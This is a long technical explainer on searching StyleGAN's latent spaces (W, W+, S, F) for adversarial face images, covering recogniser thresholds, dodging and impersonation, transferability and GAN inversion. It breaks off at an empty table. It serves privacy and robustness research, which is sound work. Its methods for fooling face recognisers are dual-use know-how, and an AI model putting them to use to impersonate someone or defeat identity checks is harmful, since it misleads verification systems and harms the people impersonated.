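# Searching StyleGAN's latent spaces (W, W+ and F) for natural-looking adversarial face images

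## What does it mean to search a face generator for an adversarial image?

A face generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture of a face. The best-known example is StyleGAN, a family of generators from researchers at Nvidia. After training on tens of thousands of portrait photographs, it produces detailed faces of people who do not exist. Small changes to the code usually make small changes to the face, such as turning the head slightly or adding a few years, so a program can gradually change one face into another.

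A face recognition model, or recogniser, takes a picture and returns a list of numbers called an embedding. Software compares two embeddings to judge whether two pictures show the same person. An adversarial image is an input designed to make a model err. To find one with a face generator, a researcher feeds each generated face to the recogniser and adjusts the generator's latent code in whatever direction brings the recogniser closer to a mistake. The result is a complete new picture of a face, ideally one that a person would take for an ordinary photograph.

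Security researchers use this search to test how robust face recognisers are, and sometimes to train more robust ones. Privacy researchers use it to alter photographs before people post them, so that a stranger's recogniser cannot link the picture to its subject. Progress in one field can set back the other. In *StyleAT*, for example, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers on images from such a search and found that the hardened models still recognised faces that the edits should have protected.

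### How a recogniser reaches a decision

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used design. Software locates five points on the face and uses them to cut out a normalised crop of 112 × 112 pixels. A convolutional network turns the crop into a vector of 512 numbers, which is then rescaled to a fixed length so that only its direction matters. Training moves the vectors for one person's photographs towards a shared direction, and an extra angular margin in the training objective keeps different people's vectors apart.

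The natural way to compare two such vectors is by the cosine of the angle θ between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Some papers use the squared distance between the vectors instead. For vectors of length one, this equals 2 − 2cos θ, so it ranks pairs by similarity in the same order.

To decide whether two faces match, the system compares their cosine similarity with a threshold. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST, describes how evaluators find that threshold. They score many pairs of images of the same person and many pairs of different people. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (how often different people are accepted as the same person) but raises the false non-match rate (how often images of the same person are rejected). For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests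 that one false match in 10,000 might be a good compromise. The papers on adversarial faces mostly use a much looser rate of one in 100.

Comparing one picture with one other is verification. Identification compares a picture with a whole gallery and returns the closest identities.

Many papers use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.167 for the face recogniser IR152. If somebody edits a photograph of Anna and compares it with her enrolled picture, a score of 0.19 is a match and a score of 0.15 is not. The threshold corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, but it is stricter than that angle suggests because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosines scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so 0.19 is more than four standard deviations above zero. Real faces have more in common than random directions do, so the threshold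 has to be set from data.

The match threshold also has to come from the right data. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) reviewed how thirteen published face-privacy methods were evaluated. Ten used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 and which no paper in the citation chain derives. They recalibrated these thresholds on 500 clean photographs, setting each at the score that only 1% of different-person pairs exceed. They did this once for aligned face crops and once for whole photographs shrunk to the recogniser's input size, which is what many of the papers use.

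| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Recalibrated, aligned crop | Recalibrated, whole photograph | False matches at copied threshold, whole photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 5.36% |

Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, so their scores are higher and the threshold should be higher too. Anna's score of 0.19 counts as a match at a threshold of 0.167 or 0.179, but not at 0.202. *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compares W, W+ and F directly, uses the copied threshold values, so this uncertainty also applies to its success rates.

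### Dodging, impersonation and recognisers nobody can inspect

An adversarial face image can be made to cause either of two errors: dodging, where the altered image no longer matches its own subject, or impersonation, where it matches a particular other person, called the target identity. If the similarity threshold for a match is set too low, dodging looks harder than it is and impersonation looks easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold for their own runs of two impersonation methods based on synthetic makeup, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

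An image can match the target without avoiding a match with Anna, and vice versa. For example, if Anna's embedding and the target's are perpendicular, an image can have a cosine of 0.5 with Anna and 0.25 with the target, and on IR152 it then matches both. This is a problem for privacy research because Li and colleagues, like much of that literature, measure protection by impersonation, and a photograph that passes for somebody else may still be traced to Anna.

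The search depends on how the recogniser's score responds to small changes in the image, and measuring that requires access to the model's internals. Researchers seldom have this access for the system they care about, so they search with a surrogate, a recogniser whose internals are available, and then test the finished image on recognisers that were not used in the search. Transferability is the extent to which the image also fools these unseen recognisers. A common design searches with three of the four recognisers in the table and tests on the fourth, holding out a different one each time. Shapira and colleagues measure transferability as the success rate on unseen recognisers divided by the success rate on the surrogate, averaged over pairs of models, so that 1 means perfect transfer.

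### From bounded noise to unrestricted images

Most research on adversarial images has added noise to the pixels of an existing photograph, under a strict limit on the norm, a measure of the size of the change. With the maximum norm limited to 16/255, for instance, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 16 of its 255 steps. The limit is used in place of a human judge, since a picture changed so little must still show what it showed before. But it also rules out many harmless changes, such as a different expression or softer light, and Li and colleagues complain that on faces the permitted noise is often visible anyway.

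A perturbation-based adversarial example has to lie within a small distance ε of a correctly classified test image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped this limit in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label a human would give and f(x) is the label the classifier gives. Perturbation-based examples are therefore a subset of unrestricted ones.

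"Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models" finds unrestricted examples by searching the latent space of a generator that produces a chosen class of image, such as handwritten sevens. It tests them on two classifiers with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that noise below a given size cannot change the answer. Under the stronger defence, such noise could succeed on at most 5.8% of images. The latent search produced images that this classifier got wrong, and human judges assigned 88.8% of them to the intended digit. These results don't violate the guarantee, because it covers only noise below the given size.

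Dropping the norm bound makes human judges necessary. Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority vote, which is adequate for digits. With faces, the judges must decide whether the picture still shows the same person, which is harder for a stranger. A year later, in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) altered the style and fine random detail of generated images, again without a norm bound, and found that training on the results improved a model's performance on clean images.

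### The search as an optimisation

Write G for the generator, w for the latent code, C for the cropping step and f for the surrogate. Let x be the original photograph and e another picture of the same person, the one on file. The search usually begins with inversion, which finds a code w for which G(w) reproduces x. For dodging, Shapira and colleagues then look for a change δ to that code:

minimise cos( f(C(G(w + δ))), f(C(e)) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

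For impersonation, a picture of the target replaces e and the search maximises the cosine. β limits how far the code may move. On LFW, a standard set of photographs, a ResNet recogniser accepted 99.1% of genuine pairs before any editing, 93.5% at β = 1, 70.8% at β = 2 and 39.5% at β = 3. At β = 3, human viewers were also much worse at confirming that the two pictures showed the same person, so part of that last drop occurs because the face itself changed, not because the recogniser made an error.

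Li and colleagues state the constraint on the image instead. They minimise one minus the cosine with the target, subject to H(x′, x) ≤ ε, where x′ is the altered picture and H measures how unnatural it looks beside the original, x. For pixel noise, H is just a norm. For unrestricted images nobody has an exact formula for H, so they use a penalty instead. A second network labels the regions of the face (eyes, nose, hair and so on) in both pictures, and the penalty grows as the two maps differ. This preserves the layout of the face but doesn't guarantee that the identity stays the same.

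The cropping step C can determine whether an attack succeeds. Parlayıcı and colleagues took finished images from a standard pixel-noise method and changed only how they fed them to the recogniser. When they aligned and cropped the face instead of shrinking the whole photograph, dodging success on unseen recognisers fell from 54.8% to 24.4%.

Since H has no agreed formula, papers report several stand-ins for it alongside the success rate:

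- Success rate is the share of test images that produce the intended error at the chosen threshold or, in identification, the share for which the target identity appears among the top N results.
- FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, summarises two sets of images by the mean and covariance of their features in an image-classification network and measures the distance between the two summaries; lower is closer.
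- LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compares two images by their features in a deep network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity; lower is more alike.
- PSNR expresses the average squared pixel difference between two images on a logarithmic scale in decibels; higher is closer.
- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure in matching patches of two images, and reaches 1 when the images are identical.

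FID describes a whole set of pictures, while LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM compare one picture with another. None of them measures identity.

### How the recogniser's gradient reaches the latent code

The optimisation works because every link from code to score is differentiable, or nearly so. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of the generated image: for each colour value, how much the score would rise if that value rose slightly. A pixel-noise method follows g directly. A latent search cannot, because it has no access to single pixels. It can only change the code, and the chain rule gives the gradient it needs:

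gradient with respect to w = Jᵀg

Here J is the generator's Jacobian, a table with a row for every colour value in the image and a column for every number in the latent code. Each column shows how the whole image changes when its number in the code changes slightly. Multiplying by Jᵀ measures how much each of these changes overlaps with the change the recogniser is most sensitive to.

A small step of size η against this gradient changes the code by −ηJᵀg, and so changes the picture by roughly −ηJJᵀg. The pixel method would have changed it by −ηg. For one small step, then, the two searches differ only by the matrix JJᵀ, which filters the recogniser's gradient g and removes any part of it that no combination of the columns of J can produce. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, and a code of 512 numbers can move it in at most 512 independent directions, so a small change to the code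 can produce almost none of the possible pixel noise.

The generator also makes the search favour some of the possible image changes over others. If a unit step in one latent direction changes the image ten times as much as a unit step in another, and the recogniser's loss is equally sensitive to both changes, the search moves the image a hundred times as far along the first. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate, such as the one Li and colleagues use, alter this weighting, but they cannot produce an image that the generator can't make.

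Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, used LPIPS to measure how much an image changes when its latent code moves in different directions. In a StyleGAN2 face model, 7 of the 512 directions in Z, the space of the generator's random input, accounted for 99% of the total change. In W, which lies one stage further into the generator, it took 153 of 512 directions to reach 99%. The directions that changed the image most corresponded to things like head pose, sex and age. When Wang and Ponce showed people pictures from four generators, 93.5% noticed a change along the most sensitive directions and only 48.5% along the least sensitive, even though the steps along the most sensitive directions were five to ten times smaller.

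Limiting how far the code moves is therefore a poor way to limit how much the face changes, since a short step in one direction can turn the head and a long step in another may do nothing visible. This also suggests that a search will tend to find the changes that need only a short step. Shapira and colleagues found that their edits mainly changed age, pose and illumination. Wang and Ponce had found much the same list of changes in the directions where a short step alters the face a lot, though they used an earlier version of the generator.

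Changing the latent space changes J, and so changes which pictures the search can reach and how hard each one is to reach. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses generated face parts as patches on a photograph and names two properties that a good space needs. It must have enough capacity to contain images that fool the surrogate, and it must be regular enough that the surrogate and the unseen recognisers respond to its images in related ways. W+ and F give the search more numbers to adjust than W does, which adds capacity but may reduce regularity.

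## What are Z, W, W+, S and F, and how much can each express?

StyleGAN2, the version of StyleGAN that Li and colleagues search, builds a face in stages. Each of the five spaces consists of the numbers at one stage. To search a space, a program changes the numbers at that stage, and the rest of the network turns them into a picture. Z and W come first, and each has 512 numbers that determine nearly everything about the face. F comes partway through drawing the picture. It has far more numbers, and most of them affect one part of the picture.

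### From random numbers to a face

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, and *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) revised it into StyleGAN2. A face begins as z, a list of 512 random numbers. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns z into the style vector w, which also has 512 numbers.

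The drawing starts from 512 grids of 4 × 4 numbers, rather than from z or w. These numbers are fixed after training and are the same for every face. Each grid is a feature map, which records how strongly some visual feature is present at each position. Convolution layers transform these maps and repeatedly double their resolution, from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. At every layer, a learned affine transform (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) converts the style vector w into style parameters, one for each incoming feature map.

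Write s_i for the style parameter of incoming map i, and k_ijq for the convolution weight that connects it to outgoing map j at kernel position q. StyleGAN2 multiplies the weights by the styles (modulation) and then rescales them (demodulation):

k′_ijq = s_i · k_ijq

k″_ijq = k′_ijq / √( Σ_i,q (k′_ijq)² + ε )

The sum runs over all incoming maps and kernel positions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Demodulation keeps the outgoing maps at roughly the same strength whatever the style. The style parameters in such a layer therefore matter only in proportion to each other. Doubling all of them changes almost nothing, because the factor of two cancels.

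At each resolution, a small extra layer called tRGB converts the current maps into a colour picture. The final image is the sum of these pictures, each enlarged to full size.

The generator also adds random noise after each convolution. A 1024-pixel StyleGAN2 has 17 noise maps, with about 2.8 million values in total, and none of the five spaces includes them. When Karras and colleagues redrew the noise in the original StyleGAN, individual hairs moved but the identity and pose stayed the same. When they later let an optimiser adjust the noise while reconstructing a photograph with StyleGAN2, parts of the picture ended up in the noise maps unless a penalty kept the maps random. This is a good reason to leave the maps out of an adversarial search, which could otherwise use them to add something close to ordinary pixel noise.

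### Z and W: one code for the whole face

StyleGAN passes Z through a mapping network because Z's random numbers follow a fixed distribution, so each kind of face has to fill a share of Z that matches its share of the training photographs. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set with no long-haired men. No part of Z should then produce a long-haired man, so the relation between Z and the faces has to be curved to leave out that combination, and moving in a straight line through Z changes several attributes at once. W doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can remove much of this curvature.

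In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers (for smiling, grey hair, lipstick and so on). They then scored how close each coordinate of a space comes to capturing only one attribute. Z scored 0.31 and W scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

A change to w reaches every layer, so it can alter the head's pose, the shape of the jaw and the skin texture together, in combinations that the generator learned from real faces. StyleGAN2's training also encourages steps of equal length in W to change the picture by equal amounts. It penalises variation in the length of Jᵀy, where J is the generator's Jacobian and y is a random image. The penalty only partly works, because Wang and Ponce's measurements showed that some directions in W still change the picture far more than others.

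Strictly, W is the set of vectors that the mapping network can produce. In practice, the name also covers any list of 512 numbers that a search may move w to, including lists that no z would produce.

### W+: a separate style vector for each layer

W+ gives each layer its own style vector. Abdal, Qin and Wonka proposed it for inversion in *Image2StyleGAN* (2019), after finding that W could not reproduce photographs well. A 1024-pixel model takes 18 vectors of 512 numbers each, so a W+ code has 9,216 numbers. W is the special case in which all 18 vectors are equal.

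Separate vectors make it possible to change the face at one scale without changing the others. Karras and colleagues showed what each scale controls by generating two faces, A and B, and copying some of B's styles into A. In their original model, which has two style inputs per resolution, the layers divide as follows.

| Layers | Resolution of the feature maps | What A takes from B |
|---|---|---|
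| Coarse (4 vectors) | 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses |
| Middle (4 vectors) | 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | Smaller facial features, details of hair style, eyes open or closed |
| Fine (10 vectors) | 64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024 | Mainly colour scheme and fine texture |

More than half of the numbers in W+ therefore belong to layers that mainly affect colour and texture. An optimiser that adjusts all 18 vectors can change colour and texture as easily as the shape of the face.

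### S: one number for each feature map

S, or StyleSpace, consists of the style parameters that the affine transforms output. Wu and colleagues count 9,088 of them in a 1024-pixel StyleGAN2, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 are in the tRGB layers.

Changing one parameter strengthens or weakens one feature map, which can have a very specific effect. In the face model, Wu and colleagues found 1,871 parameters that each consistently acted on one region of the picture, most often clothes or hair. Separate parameters controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. The tRGB parameters changed only colours, and did so across the whole image. Of the 26 attributes they examined, 16 had at least one parameter that controlled only that attribute. The ten that had none included broader attributes such as youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones.

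The number of dimensions is only an upper limit on what a space can express. S has slightly fewer dimensions than W+ but can express more. In W+, one 512-number style vector in the coarse layers sets the parameters of two layers with 512 maps each, so it cannot set all 1,024 parameters independently. In the finest layers, the last style vector sets at most 64 parameters, so at least 448 of its 512 independent directions have no effect on the picture.

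### F: a picture in progress

The other spaces all control how strongly features appear. F contains a feature map itself, and so also controls where they appear. Li and colleagues take their version, and the encoder that produces its starting values, from Kang, Kim and Cho (2021), in *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations*, where its full name is F/W+. A code in this space is a pair:

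w* = (f, w_M+), with w_M+ = {w_M, …, w_N}

The base code f is a stack of coarse feature maps, taken just before the layer that receives style vector M. The detail code w_M+ consists of the style vectors for that layer and all later ones, numbered M to N. In StyleGAN2, f is the output of an upsampling and convolution step at the chosen resolution. The program supplies f directly, so it doesn't use the earlier layers or their style vectors. Those layers would also have passed a small colour image to the later ones, but Kang and colleagues found its values were close to zero and replaced it with zeros.

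They tested f at 8 × 8 and 16 × 16. Wu and colleagues list 512 channels for the StyleGAN2 layers at both resolutions, which gives the following sizes.

| Space | What a code contains | Numbers in a 1024-pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The random input | 512 |
| W | One style vector for all layers | 512 |
| W+ | One style vector per layer | 9,216 |
| S | One style parameter per feature map | 9,088 |
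| F/W+ at 8 × 8 | 512 coarse maps and the later style vectors | 32,768 + about 8,000 |
| F/W+ at 16 × 16 | 512 coarse maps and the later style vectors | 131,072 + about 7,000 |
| Finished image | Three colour values per pixel | 3,145,728 |

Li and colleagues do not say in their main text what size of f they used in their experiments, so their F could have about 40,000 or about 138,000 numbers.

### Why a feature map can move things

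Before demodulation, incoming map x_i contributes the following to outgoing map j at position p:

s_i · Σ_q k_ijq · x_i(p + q)

The style parameter s_i is the same at every position. Suppose map i responds to the edges of eyelids. Raising s_i strengthens the edges of both eyelids without moving them. A program can change x_i(p) at individual positions, so it can strengthen the edge of one eyelid without changing the other, or move one eyelid up.

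Style vectors can still rearrange a face. The coarse ones turn the head, because later layers convert a different mix of features into a different layout. But style vectors can only produce layouts the generator has learned, and it was trained on aligned photographs, with the eyes and mouth always in about the same place. When Abdal and colleagues shifted a portrait sideways by 140 or 160 pixels, their search in W+ could fail to find a valid face.

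With a feature map, the same shift is simple. If T is a shift of the image I, and T′ is the same shift scaled down to the size of the map, then

T(I) ≈ G(T′(f), w_M+)

Each cell of a 16 × 16 map corresponds to 64 × 64 pixels of the final image, so moving the map by one cell moves the face by about 64 pixels. The style vectors need no adjustment because they act identically at every position. When Kang and colleagues tried this, the shifted face looked almost identical to the original. Small differences remained because the noise maps do not move with the face and convolutions pad each map's edges with zeros. Editing the map can also deform the face locally, for example by making the jaw slightly wider on one side.

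F replaces the coarse style vectors with a base code, f. By editing the remaining style vectors, Kang and colleagues could both turn a head and age a face when the base code was 8 × 8, but could only age the face when it was 16 × 16. An adversarial search in F can still change the pose by altering f, but it has to change thousands of numbers consistently, without a learned direction to coordinate them.

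### More numbers, more unfamiliar images

Every code in W is also a code in W+, and every W+ code corresponds to one in S. Kang and colleagues' F also contains nearly everything in W+, except the small colour picture, which they set to zero. A larger space therefore loses almost no images and adds many, but the generator was not trained on most of the codes that produce the added images.

W+ is the clearest example of this. To stop neighbouring layers from depending on each other, Karras and colleagues generated some images during training from two style vectors, switching from one to the other at a random layer. They never used more than two, so the styles for each image were set by at most 1,024 numbers, while a W+ code has 9,216.

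Karras and colleagues also tested mixing more than two vectors. In a model that used mixed vectors for 90% of its training images, FID was 4.40 with one vector, 5.11 with two, 6.88 with three and 9.03 with four. Wu and colleagues gave all 18 layers unrelated vectors and described the resulting faces as "somewhat less natural". These tests are harsher than a search, which starts from the code of a real face and usually stays fairly close to it. But they show that W+ contains poor faces as well as good ones, and that nothing in the space itself keeps a search away from the poor ones.

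W+ also contains codes for images that are not faces. Abdal and colleagues used a StyleGAN trained only on human faces and found W+ codes that reproduced cats, dogs, cars and paintings reasonably well. These codes were farther from the average face's code than those of human faces were. The distance was about 31 for human faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. When they blended two of the non-face images, outlines of human faces appeared in between. They suspect that the early layers still produce something like a face, which the later layers then cover. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues kept to W because the extended space can reproduce images that should have no latent code.

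F extends even further beyond what the generator produces in training. During training, a 16 × 16 base code depends on at most two style vectors and a few hundred noise values, which total fewer than 1,500 numbers. A search in F can set all 131,072 values of the code independently, and the earlier layers could have computed almost none of the possible combinations.

This also weakens the generator's filtering of the recogniser's gradient. A 1024 × 1024 colour image can change in about 3.1 million independent directions. A search in W can use 512 of these, or 0.016%, while a search in F with a 16 × 16 map can use up to about 4.4%. F still excludes most pixel noise, but it gives a search far more room to make changes that affect a recogniser's output and don't look like anything in particular to a person.

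How F behaves therefore depends on how the search is constrained. When Kang and colleagues invert a photograph, they keep each style vector within five standard deviations of normal codes and penalise the squared distance between f and the estimate of an encoder trained on the generator's own images. Without these constraints, the inversion reproduced the photograph just as accurately, but later edits went wrong. Li and colleagues start from the same encoder, but their stated objectives include no such penalty on f for either the inversion or the adversarial search.

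### One letter, several constructions

Papers use the letter F for different spaces, so a result for one F may not hold for another. *Delving StyleGAN Inversion for Image Editing* (Liu, Song and Chen, 2022) replaces the output of the fifth convolution layer and keeps a full W+ code beside it. *The Devil is in the Details* (Bobkov, Titov and colleagues, 2024) writes F_k for the output of layer k combined with W+. Its F_5 has 512 maps of 16 × 16, much like Kang and colleagues' larger version, but its F_9 has 512 maps of 64 × 64. Those maps hold 2,097,152 numbers, two thirds as many as the finished image, so a search there would have much of the freedom of a search over pixels. Some papers also pair F with a code other than W+. *Balancing Reconstruction and Editing Quality of GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (2023) compares F/W+ with F/S, which uses style parameters for the later layers,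 and with F/Z+, which uses a separate Z code for each of those layers.

Padding can also add information about position. A convolution normally surrounds each feature map with a border of zeros, which can give the generator a cue to position in the picture. Some textures then stay in fixed positions whatever the latent code, so that hair, for instance, keeps appearing where a photograph has a hat. *High-fidelity GAN Inversion with Padding Space* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the zeros with values chosen for each photograph and adapts the 4 × 4 starting grids in the same way. Added to W+, this padding space helps to place hats, hands and microphones correctly, while the interior of every later map still comes from the generator's own layers. It is a compromise between W+ and F, but Li and colleagues do not include it in their direct comparisons.

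StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, addresses the sticking textures by changing the generator itself. It is designed to be equivariant, meaning that when the internal maps shift or rotate, the details of the image move with them. The paper *StyleGAN3* (2023) compares the two generators on equivariance to translation and rotation as well as on FID. Moving a feature map in StyleGAN3 should move the face more cleanly than in StyleGAN2. The layers also differ, so the dimension counts given here for W+, S and F apply only to StyleGAN2.

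## What is lost when a real photograph is converted into each space?

A search for an adversarial version of Anna's picture x starts with inversion, which finds a code w₀ whose image G(w₀) closely matches x. The copy is almost never exact, so details such as an earring or the precise shape of the nose can be missing before the search begins.

For any later change δ to the code,

‖x − G(w₀ + δ)‖ ≤ ‖x − G(w₀)‖ + ‖G(w₀) − G(w₀ + δ)‖

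On the right, ‖x − G(w₀)‖ is the inversion error, and the other term is the change the search makes. A limit on δ restricts only that change. An adversarial objective doesn't reward restoring lost details, so in practice the inversion error limits how closely the final picture can resemble the photograph.

Inversion can also change the face enough to affect a recogniser. In *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2022) inverted 1,000 celebrity portraits and used the recogniser CurricularFace to compare each photograph with its inverted copy. The average cosine similarity was 0.667 for W+ and only 0.193 for W. Matching thresholds for IR152, another recogniser, range from 0.167 to 0.202. CurricularFace would need its own threshold, but many of the W copies would probably fail to match their original photographs.

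In dodging, some successes of a search that starts in W may come from the inversion, so a fair test should also report how often the inverted pictures already fail to match. Impersonation doesn't benefit in this way, because inversion errors don't move a face towards any particular target.

The measured loss varies widely between papers. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, also used the first 1,000 portraits of the same test set, but measured identity with ArcFace and got 0.80 for W and 0.85 for W+. The pixel errors in the two papers are close, so most of the gap in identity scores probably comes from how identity was measured, not from differences in the copies.

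### Three ways to find the code

The slowest way is to optimise the code separately for each photograph. Abdal and colleagues start from some code and use gradient descent to reduce

L(w) = L_percept(G(w), x) + (λ/N) ‖G(w) − x‖²

N is the number of colour values in the picture, so the last term is the average squared pixel error. L_percept compares the features that an image-classification network computes from the two pictures at four of its layers. Pixel error alone did not produce good copies. For faces, starting from the average face's code gave a final loss about 12% lower than starting from random numbers.

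Optimisation in W+ fits whatever the picture shows, including its defects. When Abdal and colleagues erased parts of a portrait, such as the nose, the inversion did not fill them in, so an image produced from W+ isn't necessarily a complete face.

An encoder is much faster because it is a neural network that converts a photograph into a code in a single pass. Researchers train it once, on many photographs, to minimise much the same reconstruction loss. For faces they usually add an identity term, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a recogniser's embeddings of the photograph and the copy. That recogniser is often ArcFace. Its similarity scores could then be too high for copies from an encoder trained to increase them, so Mao and colleagues used a different recogniser for their measurements.

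Bai and colleagues found that optimisation took 122 seconds per face picture and reached an LPIPS of 0.09. The widely used W+ encoder pSp took 0.06 seconds and reached 0.16.

Hybrid methods use optimisation to refine an encoder's first guess. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) adds 30 gradient steps in W+ because its encoder, trained mostly on healthy faces, handles severely asymmetric ones poorly. These steps weight errors around the eyes and mouth more heavily, and a mild penalty keeps the code near the average. Kang and colleagues also use a hybrid method for inversion into F. Their encoder estimates the feature map, and 1,200 optimisation steps then refine the map and the style vectors together, which takes about three minutes for a 1024-pixel picture.

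### Why a closer copy can be harder to edit

*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three properties of an inversion. Distortion is the average difference between photographs and their copies. Perceptual quality is how realistic a copy looks, regardless of the original. Editability is how well the copy can be edited using known directions in the latent space, such as "older" or "turn the head", while still looking realistic.

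They argue that reducing distortion tends to worsen the other two properties. If no W code can produce something in a photograph, an optimiser in W+ can approximate it by giving different layers unusual and mismatched vectors. The copy gets closer to the photograph, but the generator was not trained on that combination of vectors. An editing direction found in W relies on the usual relations between layers, so it may have a weaker or different effect here.

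Roich and colleagues measured this by applying the same head-turning edit at the same strength to W and W+ codes. The edit turned the head by 15 degrees with W codes and by about 11 degrees with W+ codes.

The same trade-off exists within W+. A W+ code can leave W because its 18 vectors differ from each other, or because some of them are vectors that the mapping network would not produce. Tov and colleagues designed an encoder called e4e ("encoder for editing") to limit both. It outputs one base vector and an offset for each remaining layer:

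E(x) = (w, w + Δ₁, …, w + Δ_N−1)

Here N is the number of layers that take a style vector. The training loss includes the sum of the offsets' lengths, which keeps the vectors similar. Tov and colleagues also train a small network, the latent discriminator, to distinguish real W vectors from the encoder's, and penalise the encoder when the discriminator succeeds. All offsets start at zero, and training lets one more vary at a time, beginning with the coarse layers.

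They then compared e4e with the same encoder without these constraints, which for faces is pSp. The average spread among a code's vectors was 325 for pSp and 20 for e4e. They also generated 5,000 faces from known W codes and inverted them. On average, pSp's codes were 365 away from the true ones and e4e's were 58. Staying near W made the copies worse, as expected, with LPIPS rising from 0.17 to 0.23.

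Next, 87 people chose the more realistic of two pictures. They preferred e4e's edited faces 86% of the time, which is strong evidence that codes near W are easier to edit. They preferred its unedited copies only 56% of the time for faces, compared with 94% for horses, so the trade-off between distortion and perceptual quality is real but seems weak for well-aligned faces. A W+ code far from W usually still gives a decent face, and problems mostly appear when someone edits the code.

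Tov and colleagues tested this in another way by editing a copy, inverting the edited picture, undoing the edit and measuring how far the code had drifted from its starting point. The drift was 55 for pSp and 22 for e4e. They also blended the two encoders' codes for the same photograph. As the blend moved towards W, the copy looked less like the original and the edited version looked more realistic. This suggests a gradual trade-off, although they show it with example pictures rather than measurements.

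FID gave the opposite ranking to the human judges. On faces, pSp had the lower (better) FID both before editing (25 against 31) and after (62 against 81). Tov and colleagues explain that distortion also raises FID. If an inversion gave every man a realistic beard, each picture would look natural, but the set would differ from the original photographs and its FID would rise. Similarly, details lost in inversion raise the FID between adversarial pictures and the original photographs, even if the pictures look natural.

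### How well F reproduces a photograph

Kang and colleagues inverted 50 celebrity portraits, first in their normal position and then after shifting them by 150 pixels. The table gives PSNR in decibels, where a higher value means the reconstruction is closer to the input image.

| Space | Inversion method | Normal position | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | StyleGAN2's own optimiser | 18.7 | 16.7 |
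| W+ | Abdal and colleagues' optimiser | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| W+ | Optimiser that keeps style vectors within a normal range | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| F, 8 × 8 map | Kang and colleagues' hybrid | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| F, 16 × 16 map | Kang and colleagues' hybrid | 26.5 | 26.4 |

On normally placed faces, F with a 16 × 16 map reconstructs the photograph with about 18% less squared error than unconstrained W+, a gain of less than one decibel. The gain grows to 2.5 decibels when the face is out of position. The FID gap on normally placed faces is larger (30 for F against 48 for W+), but 50 pictures are too few for a reliable FID.

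The 8 × 8 version of F reconstructs normally placed faces less accurately than unconstrained W+, even though it can represent nearly everything that W+ can. This is because Kang and colleagues constrain the style vectors and the feature map in F, while Abdal and colleagues use no constraints in W+. The 8 × 8 version of F scores 1.9 decibels higher than a W+ optimiser that constrains style vectors in the same way. A ranking of spaces by reconstruction therefore depends a good deal on how tightly each method constrains the latent code.

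A photograph reproduced well in F can still be hard to edit. A 16 × 16 feature map rules out head turns. Other edits failed when Kang and colleagues constrained only the style vectors, but worked when they also constrained the feature map.

### Changing the generator to fit the photograph

All these methods leave the generator unchanged and look for a better code. Roich and colleagues instead keep an ordinary W code and change the generator until that code produces the photograph, which they compare to throwing a dart and then moving the board. They call this method pivotal tuning.

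1. Optimise a code in W, together with the noise maps (under a penalty that keeps them random), to get a rough copy. The resulting code w_p is the pivot.
2. Hold w_p fixed and adjust the generator's weights θ to minimise LPIPS(x, G(w_p; θ)) + λ ‖x − G(w_p; θ)‖².
3. If needed, limit the side effects. At each step, draw a random W code, move a fixed distance from the pivot towards it, and penalise any difference between the old and new generators' pictures at that point.

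Mao and colleagues compared the result with the other kinds of inversion, applying the same head-turning edit at the same strength for each method. Identity is again the average CurricularFace similarity to the original photograph.

| Inversion | Identity of the copy | LPIPS | Head turn from the same edit | Identity after a 15° turn | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
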